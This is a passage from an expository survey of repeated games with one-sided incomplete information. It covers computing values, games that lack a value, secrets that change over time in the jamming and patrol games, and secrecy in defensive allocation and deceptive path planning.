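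Gilpin and Sandholm avoid this problem by fixing the candidate posteriors in advance. They rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, choose an acceptable error, such as 0.01, and lay an evenly spaced grid over the possible beliefs, with steps of that size. At each grid point, they use a linear program (an optimization problem that computers solve quickly) to find the value of the average game. They solve one more linear program to find how often to use each point, so that the posteriors average to the prior and the expected payoff is as high as possible. They prove that the answer falls short of the true value by no more than the chosen error.

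In the repair game, a grid with steps of 0.1 misses the peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. At a prior of 1/2, the best split on this grid is to points such as 0.3 and 0.7, which gives 0.8 instead of 1. Payoffs run from −2 to 4, so the rescaled error is 0.2/6, or about 0.03, well within the guaranteed 0.1. Steps of 0.25 would have given the exact answer, but only because the peaks happen to be multiples of 0.25. Some games cannot be solved exactly this way, because the defender's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities.

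The method works well with few states, even if the players have many actions. With an error of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five.

The defender makes the split specified by the output, then at every stage plays the best strategy for the average game at the posterior she has drawn. Even if the attacker found out which posterior that was, he would learn only what the split was meant to reveal. The attacker has no such compact strategy, so in Gilpin and Sandholm's method he solves a small linear program at each stage, using the record of payoffs described above.

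Games with a fixed number of stages need a different method, because the defender may want to keep revealing information until the end. Li and Shamma write the whole game as one linear program. Both players can ignore the attacker's past actions, because these contain no information about the state beyond what the defender's actions reveal. This makes the program much smaller, though it still grows exponentially with the number of stages. For discounted games that never end, Li and Shamma cut the game off after a fixed number of stages. If the first stage has 70% of the weight, each stage they add reduces the maximum error in the value by 70%.

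Later work extends these ideas to players who move continuously through space. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) notes that at any decision point the informed player needs to randomize over no more actions than there are states, and the uninformed player needs at most one more than that. This keeps the computation manageable even for games as large as football.

### Where the value can fail to exist

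A player may care about more than the long-run average. An investor may dislike fluctuations as well as low returns, and a research project may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, by Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, covers every payoff that depends only on long-run play, meaning that changing any finite number of stages does not affect it. This excludes discounted payoffs, because early stages count towards them.

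For all these payoffs, the most the informed player can guarantee is still the concavification. She needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Waiting can't help her, because the attacker can wait too, and what he does in the meantime doesn't count toward the payoff.

But the attacker may be unable to hold her to this amount. If he knows her strategy, he can track his belief and change his play whenever the belief has moved far enough. Otherwise he can't calculate the belief, and when the payoff depends on the whole infinite history, he has no daily payoffs to record either. The paper gives an example with two equally likely states, in which the players take turns choosing left or right forever.

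| Long-run play | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker keeps returning to left | −1 | 2 |
| Attacker eventually stops playing left, defender keeps returning to it | −2 | 1 |
| Both eventually stop playing left | 0 | 0 |

The defender can guarantee 1/4. In state 2, she reveals the state half the time and then always plays left, which gives her at least 1. Otherwise she always plays right. The attacker then believes state 1 has probability 2/3, and her expected payoff is 0 whether or not he keeps playing left. She reveals the state a quarter of the time overall, so she averages at least 1/4.

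If the defender knows the attacker's strategy, she can get about 1/2. She plays right until she can predict with near certainty whether he would keep playing left forever. If he would, she keeps playing right and averages (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2. If he would stop, she still plays right in state 1, for a payoff of 0, but switches to left in state 2, for a payoff of at least 1. Her average is at least 1/2 in both cases, apart from the small chance that her prediction is wrong.

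The defender can therefore guarantee only 1/4, but the attacker can't guarantee keeping her below 1/2, so the game has no value. As in the lookout's game, the result depends on who can predict whom, although here the defender has no teammate. Bar Castellon Koltun and colleagues also consider a version in which playing left counts only if a player does it in more than 10% of their turns. The gap remains, so it isn't caused by counting very rare actions. They leave open which properties of the payoff would guarantee a value.

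With ordinary long-run averages, the game can also lack a value if the attacker has a secret of his own. Renault gives an example, due to Jean-François Mertens and Zamir, in which the defender can guarantee herself only −1/4 and the attacker can only hold her to no more than 0. Every version with a fixed number of stages has a value, and these values converge as the game gets longer, but neither player has a single strategy that secures the limit in all long games.

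## Secrets that change over time

In the jamming game, once the attacker had learned which radio channel worked, he could block it for good, because the defender's secret never changed. If the working channel instead switches at random from time to time, and only the defender sees the switches, what the attacker learned a few messages ago may now be wrong, so the defender can keep using her secret.

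*The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side* (Renault, 2006) introduced games of this kind. The state follows a *Markov chain*, so its next value is random, with odds that depend only on its present value. Both players know these odds, and neither can influence them. As before, the players see each other's actions, but the attacker doesn't see the payoffs. Amounts are payoffs to the defender.

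### How a disclosure goes stale

Let p be the probability that the working channel stays the same from one message to the next. If the defender reveals nothing, the attacker's belief moves towards 1/2, and its distance from 1/2 shrinks by a factor of 2p − 1 with each message. With p = 0.9, an attacker who was certain about channel 1 gives it a probability of 0.9 one message later, then 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. With p = 2/3, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52. With p = 1/2, his knowledge is useless by the next message, so the defender can use the working channel every time and half her messages arrive.

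Drift also removes the limit on how often the defender can move the attacker's belief by a large amount, because it makes the attacker uncertain again. Renault therefore distinguishes using information from revealing something that matters in the long run, which are the same when the secret is fixed. If the chain can get from any state to any other and is aperiodic, everything the attacker learns eventually becomes outdated, so the long-run value doesn't depend on his prior.

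*The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (Gensbittel and Renault, 2018) applies the same reasoning to games in which each player has a secret. If both secrets keep changing in this way, the infinitely long game always has a value, whereas the game with two fixed secrets may not. Either player can ignore what he knows for a while, let the beliefs settle, and start again.

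Some changes don't help the defender. If the working channel alternates strictly between 1 and 2, an attacker who identifies it once knows it at every later stage. Renault also describes a three-state chain that either moves back and forth between the first two states or stays at the third permanently. What the defender discloses about which of the first two states is current becomes outdated, but what the attacker learns about whether the state is the third one stays valid, so she has to limit what she reveals about that as she would with a fixed secret.

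### The jamming game with a changing channel

Renault used the jamming game, with its payoff of 1 for each message that arrives, to illustrate how hard these values are to compute. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues solved the game for a range of p in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information* (2005).

Let m be the probability that the attacker gives to the likelier channel. Their rule for the defender is:

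- If the less likely channel works, use it.
- If the likelier channel works, use it with probability (1 − m)/m, and otherwise send over the dead channel.

If p = 2/3 and the attacker starts with a belief of 1/2, the defender follows the rule by using the working channel, and her message arrives half the time. The attacker then knows which channel worked, say A. By the next message, his belief that A works has fallen from 1 to 2/3.

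At a belief of 2/3, she uses A half the time when it works. Over 300 such messages, her choices are:

| Working channel | Sent over A | Sent over B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 |

A third of the messages get through whether the attacker jams A or B. If he jams A, the 100 messages sent over a working B arrive, and if he jams B, the 100 sent over A arrive.

Her choice also sets his next belief. If she uses A, he knows that A works, and his belief drifts back to 2/3. If she uses B, which happens two times in three, A and B are equally likely to be working, so he is back at 1/2 and she can use the working channel again. Over a long run, his belief in one channel is 2/3 for 60% of the messages and 1/2 for the other 40%. On average,

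0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4

of her messages arrive.

If she always used the working channel, the attacker would jam whichever channel she had used last, and only a third of her messages would arrive. She does better by sometimes using the dead channel. Suppose the attacker believes with probability 2/3 that A is working. If he expected her to use the working channel, he would jam A, so a message over A would be lost anyway. By sending half of those messages over B, she loses nothing now and makes him less certain later.

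Hörner and colleagues show that the defender can always limit herself to rules that leave the attacker indifferent between the channels. If a rule makes him prefer one channel, she can change it to reveal less without lowering her current payoff. Their own rule is greedy within that limit. It gives her 1 − m, the highest payoff she can get from the current message, and ignores what her choice reveals.

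For p between 1/2 and 2/3, this is good enough. The rule is optimal, and the value of the game is

p / (4p − 1).

The attacker can hold her to this amount without calculating beliefs. He remembers only the last channel she used and jams it with probability 2p/(4p − 1), which is 4/5 when p = 2/3. When p is below 1/2, the game has the same value as it does at 1 − p, because a channel that switches 60% of the time is as predictable as one that stays the same 60% of the time.

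### Where the greedy rule fails

The attacker's simple method limits the defender to p/(4p − 1) for every p from 1/2 to 1, but above 2/3 it is no longer clear that she can get that much. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, describe the attacker's belief as a climb up a ladder. Each time she uses the channel he thought likelier, he learns the state and the belief falls to the bottom rung, where m = p. Otherwise it climbs one rung. The chance of a fall is 1 − m, which is also her expected payoff from that message, so her long-run payoff is the share of messages that cause a fall. If the likelier channel has probability u₀ on the bottom rung, u₁ on the next and so on, that share is

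1 / (1 + u₀ + u₀u₁ + u₀u₁u₂ + …).

The table uses this formula for the greedy rule.

| Chance that the working channel stays the same | Ignore the secret | Always use the working channel | Greedy rule | Limit set by the attacker's simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
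| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.248 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

The two right-hand columns differ when p is above 2/3 because the attacker can no longer tell which channel is more likely from the last one she used. At p = 0.75, if he believes in A with probability 0.75 and she then uses B, his belief in A falls only to 0.58, so A is still more likely. To respond well, he has to keep track of everything she has done since the last fall.

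Bressaud and Quas construct such a response and prove that the greedy rule remains optimal up to p of about 0.719. They tested 10,000 random values between 0.719 and 0.732, and the rule passed at every one. They prove that it fails at about 0.7328, though another rule raises her average payoff per message by only about 5.5 × 10⁻²².

The greedy rule's failure is easier to see at p = 3/4. Suppose the defender departs slightly from the rule when the likelier channel has a probability of about 0.517. If the less likely channel works, she now sends over the other one 1% of the time, and if the likelier channel works, she uses it a little less often than under the greedy rule. This lowers her expected payoff from that message by 1%, but the attacker's later beliefs are better for her. Her long-run average rises from 0.35267910 to 0.35267964, or about one extra message in two million. Bressaud and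 Quas don't claim that the new rule is optimal. The value at p = 3/4 is between 0.3527 and 0.375.

They conjecture that the greedy rule is generally not optimal beyond the critical point, though there are exceptions. Hörner and colleagues had already found that it is optimal at p ≈ 0.7589, where the value is about 0.348. At that p, the attacker's belief takes only four values, so he again has a simple best response. The greedy rule does poorly when the secret is very persistent. At p = 0.9, the defender does slightly better by ignoring what she knows than by following the rule.

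*Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) gives an example in which a greedy strategy does more obvious harm. The attacker's belief is drifting up towards 1/3. If the defender stays silent, she gets 1 when the belief is 1/3 and nothing when it is 0. To maximize her current payoff, she would send a signal that splits the belief between 0 and 1/3. But the belief would have reached 1/3 without a signal, so whenever the signal moves it to 0, she later regrets sending it.

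### Hiding, revealing and waiting

In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan avoid some of these difficulties by letting the players move very often. As the time between moves shrinks towards zero, so do the chance that the state changes between one move and the next and the discount on future payoffs over that interval. In the limit, the attacker's belief changes continuously unless the defender reveals something.

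In adapted versions of three of Aumann and Maschler's games, the game stays in state 1 for a random time and then permanently switches to state 2, so the attacker's belief in state 1 drifts to 0. The switching rate equals the defender's discount rate.

In the jamming game, if the working channel switches permanently from 1 to 2, the defender should never reveal anything and should let the attacker's belief change on its own. At a starting belief of q, the game is worth q/2 − q²/3. In the game where the attacker taps one of two working channels, the defender should still use the safe channel every time.

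The remaining game is given only as a payoff matrix, but a patrol can illustrate it. The defender sends a patrol to one of two sites, and the attacker picks a site at the same moment. If they meet, a strong patrol wins and a weak one loses. The patrol starts strong, either with certainty or with some probability, and a strong patrol becomes permanently weak at a random time.

| Patrol | Defender's site | Attacker at site 1 | Attacker at site 2 |
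|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Let q be the attacker's belief that the patrol is strong. If the defender ignores her secret, her payoff is −2/3 at q = 0, rises to 0 at 1/3, stays there until 2/3 and then climbs to 2/3 at q = 1. Her best policy depends on where the belief is:

| Belief that the patrol is strong | What the defender does |
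|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/3 | Splits it at once into 0 and 1/3 |
| 1/3 | Holds it there until she discloses that the patrol is weak |
| Between 1/3 and 0.434 | Hides, and lets it slide down to 1/3 |
| Between 0.434 and 1 | Splits it at once into 0.434 and 1 |
| 1 | Holds it there until a signal drops it to 0.434 |

Suppose the attacker starts out certain that the patrol is strong. The defender earns 2/3 while he is certain, so she wants to keep him certain for as long as she can. If she never signaled, his confidence would fade. She therefore changes how she plays as soon as the patrol becomes weak, so that until he sees the change, he knows the patrol is still strong.

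The defender also gives false alarms while the patrol is strong, at about 77% of the rate at which patrols become weak. When the attacker hears an alarm, he therefore puts the probability that the patrol is still strong at 0.77/1.77, or about 0.434. Without false alarms, the first alarm would reduce that probability to 0, and the defender would lose 2/3 from then on.

After the alarm, the defender stays silent and her payoff is 0. The attacker's belief that the patrol is strong falls from 0.434 to 1/3 in about a quarter of the average time that a strong patrol lasts. If the belief fell further, she would start to lose, so at 1/3 she begins to disclose, at random moments when the patrol is weak, that it is weak. Each moment without a disclosure is then slight evidence that the patrol is still strong, which exactly offsets the downward drift and keeps the belief at 1/3. After a disclosure,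 the belief drops to 0 and stays there.

From a starting belief of 1, this policy is worth about 0.077. Permanent silence and immediate disclosure of every change are each worth 0.

If the secret were fixed, the defender would signal whenever the attacker's belief that the patrol is strong was between 1/3 and 1, moving it to one of those two values. Here the secret changes, and she stays silent while the belief is between 1/3 and 0.434. Signaling would sometimes raise the belief to 1, but that is worth less than with a fixed secret because a strong patrol doesn't last. She loses nothing by staying silent in this range, and she delays the attacker's learning that the patrol is weak.

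### How to find the boundaries

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues start at the belief where the drift stops, which is 0 in the patrol game, and work outward. They can calculate the value near that point directly, and for beliefs between 0 and 1/3 it is q − 2/3.

For beliefs just above the part already solved, they compare hiding with splitting. Both start from the same value, so the better choice is the one that makes the value rise more steeply. Let u(q) be the payoff from silence and v(q) the value of the game. If the defender hides, the gap between her current payoff and the value has to match the change in value that the drift causes. With the rates in this example, the slope is

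(u(q) − v(q)) / q.

If she splits beliefs between q and some higher belief q′, the slope is

(u(q′) − v(q)) / (2q′ − q),

and she chooses the q′ that makes this largest.

Just above 1/3, hiding gives the steeper slope. The first formula then gives v(q) = −1/(9q) for as long as she hides, and the best candidate for q′ turns out to be 1. At q = 0.4, the slope is 0.69 for hiding and 0.59 for splitting. At q = 0.5, it would be 0.44 for hiding and 0.59 for splitting. The slopes are equal when 3q² + q − 1 = 0, which gives

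q = (√13 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.434.

She splits from there up to 1, which completes the calculation. In other games the method may have to switch several times, but Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that it always ends after a finite number of steps. When the drift stops at a belief strictly between 0 and 1, they repeat the procedure downward from that point.

The boundaries depend on how the secret changes. Suppose crews can make a weak patrol strong again, but patrols weaken three times as fast as crews restore them, and the restoration rate equals the discount rate. The attacker's belief that the patrol is strong then drifts towards 1/4, and the defender hides the patrol's state only when that belief is between 1/3 and 0.386. Once the belief falls to 1/3, she makes it jump between 1/3 and 0 forever, because crews may restore a patrol after she discloses that it is weak.

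If patrols weaken only twice as fast as crews restore them, the attacker's belief drifts towards 1/3, where silence is as good as any split. The hiding interval disappears when the discount rate is three-quarters of the rate of weakening. The defender then splits any belief other than 1/3 so that it moves to 1/3, 0 or 1. Once the belief reaches 1/3, the drift no longer moves it, so she can stay silent forever.

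### Whether patience helps

In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, Shaiderman (2025) studies how caring more about the future changes the defender's payoff. The paper mainly concerns a sender who sends messages about a changing state to a receiver, who then acts. Its two main results also hold for the zero-sum games in this section.

Shaiderman proves that if drift leaves the attacker's prior unchanged, as it does a prior of 1/2 in the jamming game, the game's average value per stage never rises as the defender becomes more patient. With p = 2/3, a defender who cares only about the first message, and so doesn't mind what her action reveals, expects 0.5, while a very patient one averages 0.4.

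The defender's value depends on what the attacker believes at the start. If he starts out knowing which channel works, he jams it, and a defender who cares only about the first message gets 0. A very patient defender still averages 0.4, because the attacker's knowledge soon goes out of date. Earlier work by Lehrer and Shaiderman implies that in this symmetric game, when the attacker starts out certain, the defender's value never falls as she becomes more patient.

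Shaiderman also limits how far the value for a patient defender can be from its long-run limit. Let δ be the discount factor. If the chain can reach every state from every other and has no fixed rhythm, then for δ close enough to 1 the gap is at most a constant times

(1 − δ) × log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

For fixed secrets, the known bound is a constant times √(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9999, √(1 − δ) is 0.01 and the corresponding expression for changing secrets is about 0.0013, although the constants multiplying them may differ. Whether either bound can be tightened is an open question.

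The proof assumes *pre-play communication*, so the players may send each other any messages before each move. Like cheap talk, these messages don't change the value of the game, but they let the defender split the attacker's belief before choosing her action, so that she can suit the action to the resulting belief.

Shaiderman's argument uses an imaginary game in which chance sometimes erases the attacker's memory. Each erasure returns his belief to the prior that drift leaves unchanged, and the game in effect starts again. Frequent erasures leave the defender little future to plan for, so they have the same effect as impatience. Another player, who wants to lower her payoff, can cause extra erasures. She can undo one of these by sending a message that gives the attacker the same distribution of beliefs he would have had without the erasure. The extra erasures therefore can't push her payoff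 below what a patient defender would get, but they can hold it down to what an impatient defender would get. The impatient defender's value must therefore be at least as high as the patient defender's.

Shaiderman notes that an older argument by Sorin, originally for fixed secrets, proves the same result about patience without any messages. Suppose the attacker plays his best strategy against an impatient defender. From any stage onward, the average of her payoffs, using an impatient defender's weights, can't exceed the impatient value. If it did, he could do better by forgetting everything at that stage and starting again, since his prior would still be correct. A patient defender's payoff is a weighted average of these impatient averages, one for each starting stage, so it can't exceed the impatient value either.

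## Protecting a target without revealing which one matters

A radio operator whose working channel keeps changing can use her secret repeatedly, but posting a guard beside a wall that stays weak gives the weakness away for good. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes the resulting dilemma: spending more on a very vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also reveal the vulnerability and make the attacker more likely to choose that site.

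*Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) summarizes Powell's model, in which a defender divides her resources between two sites and an attacker then decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable the first site is. Powell finds that if an extra unit of defense does no more good at a vulnerable site than at a sturdy one, keeping the vulnerability secret generally matters more than protecting the site, and the defender divides her resources the same way however vulnerable it is. If the extra unit does more good at a vulnerable site, protecting that site may matter more than secrecy.

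### A two-site calculation

A zero-sum example, with numbers that are not Powell's, shows why the extra unit matters. The defender has 30 guards, who can split their shifts between two sites. Her loss from an attack on site 2 is 60, minus 1 for each guard there. Site 1 is equally likely to be sturdy or vulnerable, and only she knows which. Her loss from an attack on site 1 is 30 minus 1 per guard if it is sturdy, and 60 minus k per guard if it is vulnerable. The attacker sees how she has divided the guards and then attacks one site.

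Since he will choose the site where he expects to do more damage, her best division makes the two equally attractive to him.

| Effect of a guard at a vulnerable site 1 (k) | Guards at site 1 under full disclosure | Cost of full disclosure | Guards at site 1 under silence | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 if sturdy, 22.5 if vulnerable | 41.25 | 9 | 39 |
| 1 | 0 if sturdy, 15 if vulnerable | 37.5 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
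| 2 | 0 if sturdy, 10 if vulnerable | 35 | 6 | 36 |

In the first row, a defender who openly responds to a vulnerable site 1 has to move three-quarters of her guards there, where they do little good, leaving site 2 exposed. If she hides the site's state, nine guards are enough, because the attacker has to allow for a 50% chance that site 1 is sturdy. A defender who didn't know the state would also send nine. In the last row, guards are so effective at a vulnerable site that she gains by sending them where they are needed, even though the attacker can tell why they are there.

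If p is the attacker's belief that site 1 is vulnerable, the cost of her best division is

30 + 30p / (2 − (1 − k)p).

This curve is convex when k is below 1, straight when k is 1 and concave when k is above 1. Silence is therefore best when k is below 1 and full disclosure is best when k is above 1, and partial disclosure never beats both. The defender doesn't need to commit to silence in the first row. When the attacker sees nine guards at site 1, he can attack it 60% of the time, and with suitable replies to other divisions he keeps her expected cost at 39.

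Powell's defender allocates only once. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, interpret Powell's result as a form of secrecy and study multi-period games that are not zero-sum. In each period, their defender invests in either short-term measures, such as police patrols, or lasting ones, and she can announce her choice truthfully, lie about it or say nothing. Some defenders strictly prefer to lie or say nothing even when telling the truth costs less. But if the attacker learns at the start of each period how she invested in the previous one, lying or staying silent works for only one period, because he can compare her signal with her investment and identify her type. The paper considers only defenders who don't randomize, and a defender who does can keep her secret for longer, even from an attacker who sees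 everything she does.

### A real asset and a decoy

In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the defender protects one real asset among several decoys. The real asset is drawn at random from a prior that both sides know, but only she learns which one it is. The attacker moves from point to point on a map. At each step he chooses a move while she assigns a unit of resources to one asset, and each then sees what the other did. The game ends when he reaches any asset or time runs out.

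The defender tries to maximize her payoff, and the attacker tries to minimize it. In the paper's numerical example, she gains 1 for each unit she allocates to the real asset before the attacker arrives, loses 25 if he reaches it, and loses nothing if he reaches a decoy. Neither side sees the payoffs during the game, so the attacker can learn about the real asset only from her allocations.

Pan and colleagues look for a *perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, which requires each side's remaining strategy to be a best reply to the other's, given what that side knows, at every point that play can reach. For the defender, this must hold whichever asset is real. The attacker's beliefs must also follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues note that the rule doesn't apply after a move the defender would never make under her strategy, and that the definition then allows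 the attacker any belief.

### Turning deception into a linear program

The defender's probabilities at one step determine the attacker's belief at the next, where that belief multiplies her new probabilities. The expected payoff therefore contains products of unknowns, which make the best strategy hard to find. Pan and colleagues avoid the products by choosing different unknowns. They work with the joint probability of the real asset and everything she has done so far:

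- after one allocation: prior × probability of that allocation
- after two: the previous result × probability of the second allocation.

If the attacker's moves can fail, the chance of the observed outcome enters as another factor. In their example, the prior is 0.2 that Asset 0 is real and 0.8 that Asset 1 is. At the first step, the defender assigns her unit to Asset 0 with probability 0.71 if it is real and 0.16 if it is not. The joint probabilities are:

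| Real asset | First unit to Asset 0 | First unit to Asset 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.2 |
| Asset 1 | 0.128 | 0.672 | 0.8 |

The program maximizes the defender's value at the start of the game, subject to two sets of linear constraints. The first keeps the probabilities consistent by requiring each row of the table to add up to the prior, and the probabilities at later steps to add up to the one they branch from. The second limits the defender's value at each point in the game to the least she would get from any of the attacker's moves, counting both the current payoff and the values that may follow. Dividing the joint probabilities by their totals gives her strategy, so 0.142/0.2 gives the 0.71.

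Every linear program has a second program, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is the attacker's problem of choosing his moves to keep the defender's payoff low. Because the two values match, the two solutions form an equilibrium, which proves that one always exists. The attacker's program includes his prior belief but no later ones, because only the defender's strategy can change his beliefs.

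Pan and colleagues criticize earlier methods for rewarding a defender simply for misleading her opponent, which they call "deception for the sake of deception". Their linear program maximizes only the defender's final payoff. She can always guard the real asset, ignore the secret, or choose any mixture of the two, so she puts a unit on a decoy only if that improves her overall result. Unlike the lookout's problem, a linear program has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

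With two assets, the program needs five numbers for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Both players could ignore the attacker's past actions in the network game of Li and Shamma, but not here, because his moves determine where he is.

### Following the belief

The example uses a 4×4 grid with a limit of ten steps. Asset 1 is four moves from the attacker's starting point and Asset 0 is six. For the first three moves, the attacker can stay on a shortest path to both assets.

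Suppose the defender puts her first unit on Asset 0. The attacker knows her probabilities, so his belief that Asset 0 is real rises from 0.2 to 0.142/0.27, or about 0.53. For the next two steps, she assigns her units to Asset 0 whichever asset is real, so he learns nothing more.

| Moves completed | Attacker's position | Last unit went to | Belief that Asset 0 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none yet | 0.20 |
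| 1 | 3 | Asset 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 5 | Asset 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 9 | Asset 0 | 0.53 |

At position 9 the routes separate. Asset 1 is one move away and Asset 0 is three. The defender's total payoffs are now:

| Attacker heads for | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real | Average at a belief of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The two averages are equal at a belief of 26/49. The defender chose her first-step probabilities so that the attacker reaches the fork with exactly this belief. This choice leaves her worse off when Asset 1 is real, because three units have gone to a decoy and the attacker is one move away from the real asset.

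The other 73% of the time, she puts her first unit on Asset 1, and his belief that Asset 0 is real falls to about 0.08. This splits the prior of 0.2 into 0.53 and 0.08, much as the lookout split hers, except that each signal now uses up a unit of protection.

### How much the deception is worth

The defender's expected payoff in equilibrium is −16.68. If the attacker knew the real asset from the start, he would take the shortest path to it and she would guard it throughout, giving her an average payoff of 0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6. Pan and colleagues therefore put the value of her private information at 3.92, an improvement of 19%.

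Most of this gain doesn't require any signaling. If the defender put every unit on Asset 1, whichever asset was real, the attacker would learn nothing and attack Asset 1. She would get −21 when Asset 1 was real and 0 when it was a decoy. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its payoffs give the following results against an attacker who knows her rule.

| Defender's rule | Payoff |
|---|---|
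| Always guard the real asset | −20.60 |
| Always guard Asset 0 | −19.20 |
| Always guard Asset 1 | −16.80 |
| Equilibrium strategy | −16.68 |

The defender gets 3.80 of the 3.92 by always guarding the likelier asset. Choosing the probabilities carefully adds only 0.12, though it might add more on other maps or with a less lopsided prior. The 19% is what she gains because the attacker doesn't know her secret, and very little of it comes from manipulating his belief.

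Pan and colleagues also test what happens when one side departs from the equilibrium. If the defender plays her equilibrium strategy, her payoff rises to −8.32 against an attacker who moves at random and to −0.85 against one who always heads for the less likely asset. An attacker who always takes the shortest path to Asset 1 does as well as the equilibrium attacker, but if the defender knew he would do this, she could raise her payoff to −16 by guarding the real asset every time. Against the equilibrium attacker, she also loses nothing by always guarding the real asset, but an attacker who expected this would follow her first unit and lower her payoff to −20.6.

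### When she drops the pretense

A misplaced unit costs the defender 1 at any stage. What disclosure costs depends on whether the attacker can still act on it.

Suppose Asset 1 is real, the defender has put three units on Asset 0, and the attacker has just turned towards Asset 0. The payoff of 1 in the table implies that she guards the real asset during only one of his last three moves. This must be the final move, when he is already stepping into the decoy. Switching one move earlier would gain her another unit, but he would see the switch and could still turn back. If he did, she would lose 25 with at most four units in place, and end up with −21 or worse.

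Waiting for the last move is not always safe, because the attacker can delay it. This seems to explain the belief of 0.08. After three units on Asset 1, the attacker is again at position 9. If Asset 0 is the real one, the defender wants to switch to it as he steps into Asset 1. He could instead spend that move going towards Asset 0 and watch what she does. If she switches, he carries on to Asset 0 and she gets −22. If she doesn't, he goes back to Asset 1, and the detour gives her two extra units there, for −19. At a belief of 0.08, his two plans are equally good:

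- go straight to Asset 1: 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × (−21) = −19.24
- wait and see: 0.08 × (−22) + 0.92 × (−19) = −19.24.

If Asset 0 were any more likely, he would wait, and she could no longer be sure of switching safely. The average of the values after the two first-step signals, weighted by how often each signal occurs, is −16.68, which matches the paper's result.

As the attacker gets closer, the defender forfeits fewer units by guarding the wrong asset to conceal the real one, while the loss from an attack on the real asset stays at 25. A short approach therefore favors secrecy until he can no longer respond, while a long one favors openness. When Asset 0 is real, guarding it openly gives her one unit for each of the six steps he needs to reach it, minus 25 for the attack, for a total of −19. Always guarding Asset 1 gives her 0. She would prefer open guarding to always guarding Asset 1 if Asset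 0 were more than 25 steps away, or if the loss from a successful attack were less than 6.

### An attacker who hides his goal

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles. The attacker knows which of two goals he has to reach. After each of his moves, the defender sees where he went and adds resources to one of the goals in proportion to the time the move took. She can't move these resources later. He wants to find as few resources as possible at his goal, and she wants the opposite.

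In the simplest case, a road forks toward two goals. The goals share the first nine steps, and each is then six steps along its own branch. The prior is 0.6 for the left goal and 0.4 for the right. On the shared road, the defender puts every unit on the left goal because it is more likely, and after the fork she puts the rest on whichever goal the attacker is heading for. He faces 15 units if his goal is on the left and 6 if it is on the right, for an average of 11.4, compared with 15 if she had known his goal from the start. Hiding his goal for nine steps doesn't lengthen his route, since he has to walk the shared road either way.

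Going past the fork to mislead the defender further would not help the attacker. In equilibrium, she supports the likelier goal only to the extent that his move brings him closer to it than he has been before. If his goal is on the right and he takes k steps to the left, she puts k more units on the left goal. On his way back to the fork, she puts k units on the right goal, so he finds 6 + k there instead of 6.

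On more complicated maps, there may be a middle stretch where the path to the less likely goal makes only partial progress towards the other. Rostobaya and colleagues divide the route into three phases:

| Phase | Belief in the likelier goal, if the attacker is still on the route to the other one | Where the defender puts resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays at the prior | The likelier goal |
| 2 | 0.5 | Either goal, in proportion to his progress |
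| 3 | 0 | The less likely goal |

To produce the belief of 0.5, some of the attackers with the likelier goal leave the shared route at the end of phase 1. At a prior of 0.6, a third of them do. Out of 100 attackers, 60 have the likelier goal, and 20 of those leave at this point, which reveals their goal. The other 40 continue alongside the 40 attackers who have the other goal, then leave at the end of phase 2.

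In a 10×10 grid with obstacles, the attacker with the likelier goal finds 15 units on average, and the overall average is 11.4, as on the forked road. A defender who assumed that the attacker preferred efficient routes, and backed whichever goal that made more likely, would get only 11. Across 20×20 grids, the attacker's average benefit from hiding his goal fell as obstacles increased from none to 40% of the map. Obstacles can make the routes separate sooner, which leaves less time for deception, although some layouts keep the routes together for longer. From some starting points, the attacker does best to go straight to his goal.

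So the attacker's timing only partly resembles the defender's. Both stay ambiguous up to a fork and stop when pretending would lose them more than it gains. Pan's defender can wait until the last move, because a decoy allocation loses her 1 and an early disclosure could lose her over 20. Rostobaya's attacker may reveal his goal with much of the journey left, because going the wrong way hurts him at least as much as it hurts the defender.

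### An attacker who hides his map

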